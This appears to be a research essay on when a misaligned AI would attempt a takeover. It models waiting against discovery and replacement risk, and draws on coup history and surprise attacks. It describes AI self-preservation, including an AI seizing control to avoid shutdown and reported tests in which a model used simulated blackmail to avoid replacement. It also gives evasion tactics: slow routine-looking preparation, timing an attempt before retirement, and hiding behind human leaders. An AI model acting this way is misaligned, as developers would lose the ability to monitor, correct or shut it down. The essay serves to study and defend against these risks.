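The model can also test Yampolskiy's suggestion that an AI might prepare for decades because it doesn't age. An AI with g = 0.5 would do best by waiting 20 years only if λ were about 0.00002, a yearly risk of about one in 44,000. If preparation is ten times slower, a 20-year wait is more reasonable, since a λ of about 0.03 is low enough. Not ageing removes one reason to hurry, but it doesn't protect the AI from discovery or replacement. Consensus-1's long wait in *AI 2027* is easier to justify, because by then nobody could stop it.

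### What changes the best waiting time

An AI could try to lower λ by preparing more slowly. *Spies in a Barrel* (bin Oslan and Johnson, 2024) models foreign agents who hold back to reduce their chance of discovery, and a state that steps in only when espionage exceeds a tacitly agreed level. A misaligned AI might likewise gain access slowly enough that each request looks routine.

In the illustrative model, the overall chance of success depends only on the ratio of λ to g. If the AI halves its pace and the hazard also halves, it waits twice as long for the same chance. Slowing down helps only if it reduces the hazard by a larger proportion than it reduces the pace. It may reduce the risk of discovery that much if small steps attract hardly any attention. It doesn't reduce the risk of replacement, because the developer's release schedule doesn't depend on how quietly the AI behaves. When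 developers replace their systems often, a misaligned AI has to prepare quickly, which probably makes it easier to catch.

The best time to act also depends on how the AI's chance of success grows. Suppose it has almost no chance for years, until robots can do without human workers, and then its chance rises steeply, passing 50% after four years and following the curve p(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−2(t − 4))). With λ = 0.1, the best time to act is after about five and a half years, for an overall chance of 55%. With λ = 0.5, it is after about four and a half years, for an overall chance of 8%. The extra vigilance brings the attempt forward by only a year but makes success about seven times less likely. Vigilance is therefore especially valuable if an AI needs a long preparation before it has any real chance.

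Assuming a constant risk of replacement is also a simplification, because developers often decide months ahead when they will retire a model. An AI that learned its retirement date would face little risk of replacement until then, when replacement would be certain. The last weeks before that date would therefore be the natural time for an attempt.

Defenders can also undo preparation directly. In the model of decoys and intruders, the defender rearranges the network from time to time, which makes everything the intruder has learned useless. Yearly resets like this would cap the chance of success at 39% for an AI with g = 0.5, and resets every three months would cap it at 12%. A minister's confidence in an adviser who has been right for three years is harder to reset than passwords and permissions, which are easy to change.

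### The argument that AIs cannot afford to wait

λ is hard to estimate. Past conspiracies offer some guide to the rate of discovery, but human plotters did not face retraining. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that retraining could be the largest risk. It describes an AI that is still in training and has a goal that makes no sense to people. If training replaces this goal with another just as strange, people lose nothing, but the AI loses everything it was working towards.

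An AI that has worked out what its trainers want can get high scores whatever its real goal is, so training puts no particular pressure on that goal to change. According to the essay, nothing in training would preserve the goal either, and it might drift as a side effect of other changes. A clever enough AI might learn to influence its own training so that its goal survived. If it learned this before it became able to attempt a takeover, it could safely wait while its abilities grew. Otherwise, its first attempt would be hurried and badly prepared.

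The essay also considers risks outside training. A developer might abandon a model because a better one has arrived, or because the board has fired the chief executive. The author guesses that these risks are smaller than the risk from retraining. But an AI can do less about them, so they limit how long even a very secure AI can wait.

An AI under this pressure would act as soon as it had a tolerable chance of success. The essay calls the weakest such system the "minimum viable takeover AI" and suggests that it might still be worse than people at many mental tasks. If so, defenders could use strategies that would be useless against a superintelligence, but they couldn't rely on the first dangerous AI being too weak to try anything.

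There is some experimental evidence that the threat of replacement can affect what AI systems do. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) summarises tests that Anthropic published in June 2025, in which a model read a fictional company's emails and could discover that an AI with different goals was about to replace it. In many cases the model acted against the company, sometimes by simulated blackmail. This is consistent with the idea that the threat of replacement makes open action more likely, although the company was invented and the tests did not involve a takeover.

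In several replies to the essay, commenters question whether an early system would judge its timing well. One expects some AIs to act too early and others to wait too long. Another thinks any AI with more than about a 5% chance of taking over would already be quite rational. The first answers that an AI may understand the world well and still reason badly about its own values and future selves, because training has not selected for that skill.

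If behaviour varies between AIs, defenders may get a warning from the most reckless one. When ten AIs each have an independent 10% chance of acting too early, the chance that at least one does is about 65%. Copies of the same model would not be independent, though, and might all wait.

### Whether the AI cares about its successor

The essay's argument holds only if the AI regards retraining or replacement as a loss. It may not, as in Bostrom's example of an AI that accepts shutdown because it expects a successor with similar goals. Such an AI would regard replacement as a loss only if its successor had different goals.

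The illustrative model can include successors that share the AI's goals. Suppose g is 0.5, the hazard of discovery is 0.1 and the hazard of replacement is 0.5. If successors never share the AI's goals, λ is 0.6, and the AI's best time to act is after 1.2 years, with a 22% chance of taking over. If nine out of ten successors would share its goals and could continue its preparations, only a tenth of the replacement hazard counts, and λ falls to 0.15. The best time to act is then after 2.9 years, and the chance that the AI or a successor takes over rises to 50%. Frequent replacement therefore protects much better if developers don't keep reproducing the same hidden goal.

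*Can the AI afford to wait?* suggests that an AI might accept a small change in its goal in exchange for a large gain in ability. After ten such changes, it might want something quite different, even though it had accepted each one. Towards the end, it might no longer want to resist.

Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent must protect its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that it need not, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal, and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to study how agents with randomly chosen desires would behave, and finds that rationality biases them towards preserving those desires. The two claims are compatible, since rationality could permit an agent to abandon its goals and still usually favour keeping them.

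When an AI would act depends on what it currently wants to happen after its goals have changed. If it wants the world to be full of a certain kind of factory in 50 years, retraining this year is a threat, because the retrained AI won't build those factories. If it only wants to do well on its present task, it has little reason to hurry, or to take over at all.

### Trade as an alternative

An AI has options besides waiting and attacking. One reply to *Can the AI afford to wait?* lists trading with people, asking for legal rights, and publicly arguing for its values. Those arguments might keep influencing people even after developers deleted the AI. The commenter expects an AI that is weaker than the rest of the world combined to prefer these options to a takeover attempt that would probably fail. The essay's author largely agreed, and said that takeover looks much less interesting to an AI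 that is unlikely to succeed.

Carlsmith's essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* organises this comparison. An AI weighs its best takeover plan against its "best benign alternative", the best thing it can do without taking over. Five factors decide the matter:

1. how good the benign alternative is for the AI
2. how much it values the world it would control after a takeover
3. how much it objects to the things it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing
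4. how likely it is to succeed
5. how bad failure would be for it

The AI also has to care about a long enough period for a takeover to be useful. If it only wants to deliver a coffee within five minutes, and it can't take over the world in that time, a takeover won't help it.

Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk assumes an AI that could take over very easily and in many ways. Other factors in the AI's decision hardly matter then, but they matter a great deal once success is uncertain. Suppose the AI values a successful takeover at 100, the benign alternative at 40 and failure at 0. It should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 40%. If failure is worth −100 because people would destroy everything the AI cares about, it needs a chance above 70%.

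The value of success can also fall. Someone might gladly rule a peaceful, prosperous kingdom but not want to rule it after a nuclear war. If an AI can take over only by destroying most of what it wants, or has to share control with other AIs that have different aims, trade becomes more attractive.

A commenter under *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* points out that almost everyone lives among stronger people and institutions that don't share all their values, yet these rarely take everything from them by force. This is a fair point against the idea that different values always lead to conquest. But much of this peace depends on laws, and on people having roughly similar abilities, which makes robbing each other risky. An AI that could defeat everyone at little risk would not have these reasons to hold back.

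Trade is also difficult because a misaligned AI can't negotiate over its goals without revealing that they differ from its developers' goals, and the developers' obvious response is to retrain it. Even if they promise not to, the AI may expect their successors to break the promise. The AI would therefore do better by compromising than by seizing power only if a takeover is risky or has other serious drawbacks, people can provide something it wants, and it has reason to believe they will keep to the deal.

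If those conditions hold, vigilance can prevent an attempt. In the illustrative model, suppose cooperation is worth 30% as much to the AI as a complete takeover, and failure carries no penalty. At λ = 0.1, the AI's overall chance of success is 58%, so it does better by plotting. At λ = 0.5, that chance falls to 25%, so it does better by cooperating. If cooperation were worth 10%, the same vigilance would only make the AI act sooner.

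### When humans and AIs fear each other

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, an AI receives a reward of 1 at each step for as long as it runs, and it values a reward at the next step at γ times the same reward now. Humans shut it down with probability q at each step. At any time, the AI can give up an amount of reward, C, to seize control permanently, and the attempt always succeeds.

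An AI that cooperates expects a total reward of 1/(1 − γ(1 − q)). One that seizes control immediately expects γ/(1 − γ) − C. Seizing control is therefore better if C is less than

γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − q))

An AI with γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown at each step would give up as much as 99 − 50.25 = 48.75 steps' worth of reward to be safe from shutdown. A very short-sighted AI, with γ = 0.5, would not seize control even if doing so carried no penalty and it faced a 50% risk of shutdown at each step.

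The far-sighted AI's willingness to seize control depends largely on the threat of shutdown. When the chance of shutdown is 1% per step, the AI would accept a penalty of up to about 49 steps of reward to seize control. At 0.1%, it would accept only about 8. With no threat of shutdown, it would not seize control even if there were no penalty, because it would still lose a step of reward while doing so.

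This model can explain why an AI would seize power, but not why it would prepare slowly. The attempt always succeeds and its downside never changes, so the AI should act either immediately or never. Saklakov notes that the analysis would be more complicated if waiting made success more likely or reduced the downside. An AI would wait under those conditions. Humans in the model can also offer the AI only continued operation, so the model can't show whether a better bargain would keep the AI from seizing power.

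Saklakov then considers how the humans would respond. He argues that no stable peace is possible if the AI would lose nothing by seizing control. The humans foresee the betrayal and prefer to shut the AI down first, and the AI foresees the shutdown and has no reason to cooperate. This argument assumes that both sides know each other's incentives. An AI that is preparing covertly tries to hide its incentives, so the humans may trust a dangerous system or shut down a harmless one.

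In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether a small initial chance of attack between two rational sides could grow because each fears what the other fears. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a similar danger between humans and AI, in which people fear that an AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects them to try to shut it down.

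An AI decides when to act based on the hazard it believes it faces, which may differ from the real one. If it believes λ is 0.1 when the true figure is 0.5, it plans to wait 3.6 years, and its real chance of taking over is 14%. Had it known the true figure, it would have acted earlier and had a 25% chance. Secret monitoring therefore catches more plots than announced monitoring, because it doesn't make the AI hurry, but it can't deter an AI that doesn't know about it. If cooperation is worth 30% as much to the AI as a takeover, defenders do better to announce the monitoring, since an AI that believes them has no reason to attempt a takeover.

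## What do coup plots show about long preparation and fast seizure?

A coup d'état is an attempt by soldiers or officials to remove their own government illegally. The planners usually spend months or years finding allies, then try to take power within a day or so. Military plotters have often had to choose between waiting and acting, and historians know the results of many of those choices. Coups therefore provide a lot of evidence about slow preparation and fast seizure, although it is less complete than it looks.

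### Two accounts of how a coup works

The strategist Edward Luttwak's classic *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* (1968, revised in 2016) describes a coup as "the infiltration of a small but critical segment of the state apparatus", which the plotters then use to take control of the rest from the government. Unlike a revolution, which breaks up the old state, a coup leaves the ministries, the police and the tax office in place and changes who gives the orders. Luttwak compares a coup to taking over the controls of a machine that is already moving fast.

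The plotters are usually much weaker than the state. Suppose an army has 50 battalions and the plotters command three. They would lose a week-long fight against the other 47, so they have to take power before most of those battalions can find out what is happening, agree on a response and arrive. This works only if the plotters have already recruited the right three commanders and have some reason to think that others nearby will stand aside. On Luttwak's account, most of the work is recruitment, and most of the time passes before the day of the coup. General Mohamed Oufkir reportedly studied Luttwak's book before leading a failed plot against the Moroccan government in 1972.

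In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh (2014) places more emphasis on the day of the coup. He interviewed coup participants for 300 hours and assembled data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. Singh argues that a coup is mostly a coordination game, in which each officer wants to end up on the same side as the others and so acts on a guess about what they will do. He also considers two other models of a coup, as a battle that the stronger side wins and as an election within the armed forces that the more popular side wins.

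To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an officer gains 1 by joining a coup that succeeds and loses 4 by joining one that fails. If he stays loyal, he loses 1 when the coup succeeds and nothing when it fails. If the coup succeeds with probability p, joining is worth p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4, and staying loyal is worth −p, so he does better by joining when p is above two-thirds. If all the officers think the coup has a 60% chance, they all stay loyal and it fails. If a confident broadcast persuades them that the chance is 70%, they all join and it succeeds, even though their opinion of the government hasn't changed.

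On this account, plotters can start with fewer recruits, because they can win over most of the army during the seizure by making success look inevitable. Preparation gives them the means to make that inevitability believable. Luttwak's book covers this less. In an admiring 1980 review, Richard Clutterbuck complained that it neglected the news media's role in deciding whether a coup succeeds.

The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* objects that one of Singh's own cases fits his coordination theory badly. Mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters in that case, and the reviewer concludes that loyalty mattered more than messaging. He also doubts Singh's claim that the high failure rate of coups by lower-ranking soldiers supports the theory. Junior officers may find it harder to look like winners, but they also command fewer troops, so Luttwak would expect them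 to fail more often too.

Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021) separate coups "from above", in which leading officers move against civilian elites and the executive, from coups "from below" by the lower and middle ranks. The two accounts probably apply in different proportions to each type. A chief of staff has less need to recruit in secret, because his subordinates are used to obeying him. A captain has to build a network first, and on the day of the coup he still has to persuade strangers that he is winning.

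Both accounts explain why the seizure is short. For Luttwak, a long seizure gives loyal forces time to arrive, while for Singh it gives undecided officers time to doubt. But the accounts imply different safeguards. A government should watch for networks forming in important units if recruitment decides the result. If expectations decide it, the government also needs a fast and credible way to tell its soldiers that it is still in charge.

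### The plots that nobody launched

Powell and Thyne (2011) counted 457 coup attempts in 94 countries in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. They count an attempt only if it is illegal and overt, comes from the military or other elites inside the state, and aims to unseat the sitting executive. They count it as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. The 1991 Soviet coup failed by this definition because the plotters deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days.

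Powell and Thyne admit that their one-week threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and other researchers use different ones. Marshall and Marshall (2016), in *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015 Codebook*, require a month in power. The number of attempts also depends on how a coup attempt is defined, which is presumably why Singh counts more of them over a shorter period.

A success rate of about half is surprisingly high for people trying to overthrow a state, but it covers only the plots that reached an open attempt. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours because large news organisations often ignore them and governments have reasons to invent them. In October 2000, for example, the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, and nobody can say whether they would have acted.

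Colpus, a newer dataset that Chin, Carter and Wright introduced in *Varieties of Coups D'état* (2021), also counts only attempts. Chin explains in *When Are Coups Fake News?* (2020) that the team excluded 27 events, classing them as plots, because of credible concerns that they were staged. The team counted 14 other cases as attempts even though at least one group denied that an attempt had happened. Colpus can help separate real attempts from doubtful ones, but it can't show what share of plots end before an attempt.

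The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, includes plots that the authorities discovered and stopped. Its current version lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. By this count, 54% of launched coups succeeded, but only 41% of all recorded plots did. An earlier version, which ran to 2023, had 443 successful coups and 205 conspiracies. The count of conspiracies has since risen by 37%, compared with 7% for successful coups. Few of the additions can be events from after 2023, so the number of known plots seems to depend heavily on how hard researchers look.

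In *Sourcing and Bias in the Study of Coups*, Ben Hammou, Powell and Sellers (2023) searched much more thoroughly, looking for every coup, attempt, plot and rumour in Syria, Saudi Arabia and Jordan between 1949 and 1968. They did this without first consulting existing datasets. Besides Western newspapers, they used Arabic and regional newspapers, memoirs, specialist histories and declassified British and American documents. They found 62 events.

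| Country | Successful coups | Failed attempts | Plots and rumours, never launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria | 12 | 6 | 19 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Jordan | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Total | 13 | 9 | 40 |

Of the 22 coups that were launched, 59% succeeded, but the success rate falls to 21% when the 40 plots that were never launched are included. Colpus has the same totals of successful and failed coups for these countries, so researchers already had a good record of launched coups. Their record of other plots was poor, since the Cline Center and the dataset by Marshall and Marshall each listed only six for the same countries and years, while Ben Hammou and colleagues list 40. Ben Hammou and colleagues also show that there was plotting in Jordan and Saudi Arabia, which have a reputation for having avoided the coups of the period.

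The 21% figure could still be too low or too high. Some of the 40 plots may have been idle talk, or inventions by a government that wanted an excuse for arrests. John Chin cites Ferdinand Marcos, who faked an assassination attempt on his defence minister in 1972 as a pretext for martial law in the Philippines. If half of the 40 were not real plots, the success rate would be 31%. But plotters who gave up quietly and never wrote memoirs have left no trace. If there was one such plot for each of the 40, the rate would be about 13%.

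Whether an event counts as a coup attempt or only a plot can depend on which newspapers a researcher reads. Colpus classed the Syrian events of August 1968 as a plot because its reports all came from a single Lebanese newspaper, more than a week later. Ben Hammou and colleagues found that another newspaper, *al-Hayat*, had described fighting between army units in Aleppo, so they counted the events as a failed coup.

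Launched coups are also unrepresentative of coup plots because plotters choose whether to launch. Plotters who expect to fail can wait or give up, which raises the success rate among launched coups. Others attack in a hurry because they expect to be arrested, which lowers it. It is hard to tell which effect is larger. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* uses a statistical method designed for this selection problem, which estimates the chance of an attempt together with its chance of success.

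A sample of launched coups may also mislead people about how long plotters prepare. Suppose 100 plots need six months and another 100 need three years, and each has a 30% chance of discovery per year. About 84 of the short plots and 34 of the long ones would survive to launch. Someone who studied only the launches would conclude that 71% of plots were short, when only half were. The long plots that survived might also be the work of unusually careful people, which would make long secrecy look easier than it is.

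Published AI takeover scenarios have a similar bias. Most follow an AI that reaches its final step, because a plan that engineers stop early makes a poor story.

### Five plots compared

The following cases are all well known, so they can't show what is typical, but they show that long preparation, fast seizure and success don't always go together.

| Plot | Preparation | Plotters | Seizure | Outcome |
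|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 1936 | March to July | Hundreds of officers | Several days, incomplete | Partial success, then civil war |
| Egypt, 1952 | About three years | Fewer than a hundred officers | One night; king gone within days | Success |
| Chile, 1973 | Months, with no clear start | Finally the heads of the armed services | Less than a day | Success |
| Spain, 1982 | Unclear; date set for 27 October | A small group of officers | None | Uncovered on 2 October |
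| Turkey, 2016 | Disputed | Thousands took part, many perhaps unknowingly | About one night | Failure |

In March 1936, soon after a left-wing coalition won the Spanish elections, several generals met in Madrid to discuss a rising. General Emilio Mola coordinated the plot, which eventually drew in hundreds of officers. The government distrusted some of the generals and had posted them far from the capital, but it did not arrest them. The rising began in Spanish Morocco on 17 July and spread to the mainland over the next two days. It succeeded in some cities but failed in Madrid and Barcelona, and nearly three years of war followed.

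Luttwak's account fits this case well. The plotters had enough support to start but not enough to finish before their opponents organised, and once the seizure lasted more than a few days, it became a different kind of contest. Singh's account also fits, because neither side could persuade the whole army that it had won. A failed coup can therefore do far more damage than a successful one.

In Egypt, the Free Officers around Gamal Abdel Nasser had been organising for about three years when they learned in July 1952 that the authorities were closing in. They brought their coup forward to the night of 22 July. The plan leaked again that evening, and senior commanders gathered at army headquarters to respond. In the usual account, one rebel unit set out an hour early by mistake and captured the headquarters with the commanders inside. The coup's success may have depended on that mistake.

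Turkey's plotters may also have acted early, with the opposite result. On the evening of 15 July 2016, soldiers blocked bridges in Istanbul and aircraft flew low over Ankara. Turkish prosecutors say the plotters had planned to start at three the next morning, but began early because an officer had reported the plot to the intelligence service that afternoon. Much of the evidence for this comes from the Turkish state and from suspects in its custody, so it deserves some caution. But the timing supports it, since plotters would be unlikely to choose a Friday evening, when the streets are full, to take control of a city.

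President Erdoğan then spoke live on television through a journalist's phone and called people onto the streets. Senior commanders also condemned the coup, and by the next morning it had collapsed. In Singh's terms, the plotters could no longer credibly claim that they had already won. Luttwak would add that they had failed to neutralise the leader or enough of the army. The Turkish armed forces later counted 8,651 participants, about 1.5% of their personnel, including conscripts and cadets. Many of them said they had thought they were on an exercise.

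The government blames the movement of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher who lived in the United States until his death in 2024, and Turkish courts have convicted many officers on that basis. Gülen denied ordering the coup. There is substantial evidence that some of his followers took part, but outside observers disagree about whether he directed them and how many officers joined for other reasons. The preparation took decades if the movement placed its followers in the army with a coup in mind, but it may have taken only months if a mixed group of officers came together because they feared a coming purge. The same ambiguity arises when an AI gains influence before it forms a plan. Some of the government's critics have suggested that it staged the coup, but John Chin says it did not, though Erdoğan used the coup to justify a wide crackdown.

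Plotters in Spain chose 27 October 1982 for their coup, the day before a general election, but investigators uncovered the plot on 2 October, 25 days ahead. Spain had reason to take such plans seriously, because civil guards had stormed its parliament in February 1981. Arresting a few officers stopped the plot, and no troops moved. The plot doesn't count as an attempt under Powell and Thyne's rules, so their data leave out this success for the defenders.

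All five governments had some warning. Spain's had weeks in 1982 and months in 1936, but in 1936 it did too little in response. Turkey's had only hours, yet it survived. A longer warning helps only a government that believes it and still has people who will carry out its orders.

### How far the comparison carries to AI

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Ze Shen Chin, 2025) uses Chile's 1973 military coup as a precedent for a sudden AI takeover. On 11 September, the military overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule. Six months earlier, Allende's coalition had won 44% of the vote, up from 36% in 1970. This growing support did not protect him, because he could do little to stop the armed forces from defecting. The dictatorship that followed lasted 17 years.

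Ze Shen Chin uses this to illustrate that an established system can quickly lose control to a powerful entity with different aims, and that the loss is hard to prevent or reverse. He acknowledges that humans carried out the entire coup, but finds it conceivable that a sufficiently autonomous AI could organise something similar by coordinating people remotely. He adds that prevention would be harder if the AI showed few detectable signs and gained power rapidly.

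The comparison is reasonable for speed and reversal but weaker for secrecy. A tank regiment had already rebelled in Santiago in June 1973, and the army's commander, who opposed a coup, resigned in August after losing the support of his generals. Allende knew he was in danger, but he needed the army to protect him from a coup by its own officers. Chile is therefore a better precedent for an AI that people suspect but already depend on, like Agent-5 in *AI 2027*, than for one that nobody suspects.

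Coup plotters start with a position inside the armed forces, an advantage that an AI may not have. A colonel has troops, weapons and experience of command before he recruits anyone. An AI system that writes software for a company has none of these. Its inside access is to the company's computers, which could give it computing power but not an army. It could gain military influence by advising commanders, running weapons, or finding officers to act for it, but each of these would require more preparation.

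Powell and Thyne count a foreign-backed overthrow as a coup only if the foreigners play a supporting role. They include Iran in 1953, where the CIA helped but Iranians overthrew the prime minister, and exclude Uganda in 1979, where Tanzania's army drove out Idi Amin. An AI that worked through ambitious generals would resemble the Iranian case, so the record of coups would be quite informative about it. The record would be little help in judging the chances of an AI that attacked with its own drones, because that would resemble an invasion.

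The plotters' other advantage is that they take over a working state. Luttwak argues that a coup needs a country with concentrated power, enough independence that no foreign state can intervene to undo it, and an organised bureaucracy that the plotters can take control of. The new rulers don't have to build power stations or train tax inspectors, because the existing staff come back to work. This is a large part of why the seizure can be so short.

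Whether an AI would inherit a working government and its staff, as coup leaders do, depends on how it took over. If it ruled through human leaders whom people accepted as their government, most officials might never know that anything had changed. If it killed most people, it would lose both the government and its staff, so it would first have to prepare the robots or captive workers described in published scenarios. Quick seizures of power in past coups are therefore weak evidence that a violent AI takeover could follow an equally short preparation.

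A plot might be easier in some ways for an AI than for humans. A colonel who approaches the wrong major may end up in prison, so recruitment is slow and risky. Copies of one AI that shared the same goals would not have to recruit each other, and they could supply much of the skilled labour. They could not supply official authority, so the AI would still need people or control of the systems that people obey.

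Human soldiers can also refuse orders, and Singh's theory treats their decisions as central to whether a coup succeeds. They may join the side they expect to win because life under a junta is tolerable for an officer who backed it. An AI that openly threatened everyone would give them much less reason to join, however likely it was to win, so it would have a strong motive to hide behind a human leader. Soldiers' ability to refuse would no longer protect against a coup if armies replaced them with machines that do not refuse, because whoever controlled the machines would not have to convince anybody.

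Finally, coups tend to have a late point of no return. In Egypt and Turkey, the outcome was still undecided after the troops had started moving, and the Soviet government of 1991 recovered after three days. A government that responds within hours can sometimes defeat a coup, but the same response to the attack in *AI 2027* would come years after the point of no return.

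## What do surprise attacks show about long preparation and sudden action?

Coup plotters work for the state they attack, but countries that attack by surprise are usually already enemies of their victims. The victims watch them with spies, radar and codebreakers, so they could reasonably be expected to notice a year of preparation. In the best-documented cases, the victims did notice much of it, and the attack still surprised them.

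### What surprise gives an attacker

Surprise lets an attacker operate for a while against an enemy that isn't fighting back. In *Theory of Surprise*, a lecture on military intelligence, Wirtz imagines a unit driving along a motorway to seize an objective. If nobody has blown up the bridges or blocked the road, its planners can calculate the arrival time from its speed. Wirtz quotes Edward Luttwak, who also wrote the handbook on coups, as saying that without a reacting enemy "the conduct of war becomes mere administration".

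The advantage of surprise fades quickly. The first wave of Japanese aircraft at Pearl Harbor apparently suffered few losses. By the time the second wave left, about two hours later, Japan had lost 29 aircraft, even though the first wave had already damaged the island's defences. On 11 September 2001, passengers on the fourth hijacked plane learned by phone what was probably going to happen to them and stopped the hijackers from completing the mission. An attacker that depends on surprise therefore has to do most of its damage early. The same would be true of an AI unless it could win an open fight.

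Weak attackers have the most to gain from surprise, and strong defenders tend to dismiss what weak attackers might try. Wirtz takes this point from Michael Handel, a scholar of intelligence, who called it a paradox of risk. An attack that looks suicidal seems unlikely, so the defender doesn't prepare for it, which makes it less risky. In September 1962 the CIA correctly judged that putting nuclear missiles in Cuba would be dangerous for the Soviet Union, but it wrongly predicted that the danger would stop the Soviets from doing it. Khrushchev's own advisers had given him much the same warning, and he sent the missiles anyway.

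Developers could make this mistake about a misaligned AI. They might ignore signs of a takeover attempt because it sounds absurd for a system that runs on their own computers. Even if the attempt has little chance of success, the AI might still make it, because an AI can overrate its chances as Khrushchev did.

### Signals, noise and disbelief

Before Pearl Harbor, several American agencies held evidence that pointed to a Japanese attack there. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter called such evidence "signals" and the mass of misleading or irrelevant evidence "noise". Much of the noise suggested that Japan would move south or into Siberia. Bureaucracy delayed some signals, and secrecy rules kept others from people who could have used them, so nobody at the centre combined the evidence.

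A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the chance of an attack in any given week is 1%. A certain sign, such as a change in radio traffic, appears in 80% of the weeks before an attack and in 5% of other weeks. By Bayes' rule, an agency that sees the sign should put the probability of an attack at

(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 14%

A second agency sees a different sign that is equally reliable and independent of the first, so it also puts the probability of an attack at 14%. If the two agencies share their evidence, the probability rises to 72%. Until then, each has good reason to think that an attack probably isn't coming, and neither has made a mistake.

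The attacker can also add noise by holding frequent exercises. If the first sign then appears in 40% of ordinary weeks, seeing it raises the probability of an attack only from 1% to 2%, even if the defender sees every troop movement.

The political scientist Richard Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, puts less of the blame on analysts and more on the leaders they report to, who often dismiss correct estimates. In his later book *Surprise Attack*, he also blames political leaders' disbelief rather than a failure by intelligence services to warn them. Wohlstetter's account suggests that defenders should pool their information, but if Betts is right, pooling it would help less than they hope. He thinks most proposed cures, such as worst-case analysis or appointing a devil's advocate, either take more time than leaders have or create new problems.

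One such problem is false alarms. Suppose that mobilising an army costs 1 unit and that failing to mobilise before an attack causes 20 units of damage. The government should mobilise whenever the probability of an attack is above 5%. If it mobilises at 14%, no attack will come about six times out of seven. The policy is sensible, but it looks like repeated panic to the people who pay for the mobilisations, and they may stop responding after a few false alarms. Wirtz lists this "cry-wolf syndrome" among the standard obstacles to good intelligence.

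An analyst can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence, but waiting uses up warning time. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models this choice, with Pearl Harbor as its case. An analyst can also avoid false alarms by never predicting an attack. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office official who denied every prediction of war between 1903 and 1950 and boasted that he had been wrong only twice. His accuracy was about 96%, but the two errors were presumably the world wars.

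AI developers would face the same incentives. A company that has suspended a profitable system six times and found nothing will probably hesitate to do so again.

### Two attacks on watchful states

The table gives the dates of four surprise attacks. The end of the opening blow is partly a matter of judgement, especially in 1973, when fighting continued without a break.

| Attack | First planning | First available sign | Start of action | End of opening blow |
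|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor | January 1941 | 27 January 1941, a rumour in Tokyo | 7 December 1941, shortly before 8 a.m. | About two hours later |
| Egypt and Syria against Israel | 24 October 1972 | Spring 1973, reports of preparations for war | 6 October 1973, 2 p.m. | About a day later |
| Pagers in Lebanon | 2022; walkie-talkies by 2015 | 2015, when the first rigged devices arrived | 17 September 2024, 3:30 p.m. | 18 September 2024 |
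| Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb | November 2023 | Not publicly known | 1 June 2025 | The same day |

Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto proposed the attack on Pearl Harbor in a letter to Japan's navy minister on 7 January 1941. Less than three weeks later, the American ambassador in Tokyo reported a rumour that Japan was planning such an attack. Naval intelligence told the fleet's commander that it did not believe the rumour, which may have been only gossip. In October, American codebreakers translated a request from Tokyo for the positions of ships inside the harbour. Japan was also collecting information about ships in other ports, so the request was less revealing than it looks now.

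On 27 November, Washington sent its Pacific commanders an explicit warning of war, but the possible targets it listed were in South-East Asia. The army commander in Hawaii was worried mainly about sabotage, so he parked his aircraft close together to make them easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb. On the morning of the attack, a radar station detected the approaching planes more than 50 minutes before the first bombs fell. The officer who took the station's report assumed the planes were American bombers due that morning.

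Northridge, in *Pearl Harbor: Estimating Then and Now*, an article the CIA later declassified, says that nobody in the American defence establishment suspected the presence of the Japanese fleet, even though many omens had pointed to war in the preceding weeks. Washington had weeks of warning that war was near, but perhaps an hour of clear warning about where it would start. To use that hour, the forces in Hawaii would have needed to set up in advance a way to act on a radar report within minutes.

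In 1973, Israel had better information but a firmer reason to disbelieve it. According to the scholar Ofer Israeli, President Anwar Sadat gave the instruction to prepare for war on 24 October 1972. Egypt then worked on its plans, its secrecy and the crossing of the Suez Canal. Przybyło's *Egipskie przygotowania do forsowania Kanału Sueskiego podczas wojny Jom Kippur* describes how Egyptian troops practised the crossing in exercises. Israeli military intelligence assumed that Egypt would not fight until it could strike Israel's interior, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. This assumption became known as "the conception".

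The assumption would have made sense if Egypt had hoped to defeat Israel outright. But Meek explains in *The Illusion of Defeat*, a US Army study, that Sadat was planning a war for limited objectives. He could achieve a lot by taking and holding a strip of land on the far side of the canal, and he didn't need long-range bombers for that.

In May 1973, the Israeli command thought war was more likely than it did in October, but no attack came in May. Betts, citing Handel, reports that the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility as a result. Elazar complained that he could no longer argue effectively with the intelligence officers, and in the autumn, when he was right, he failed to persuade his colleagues.

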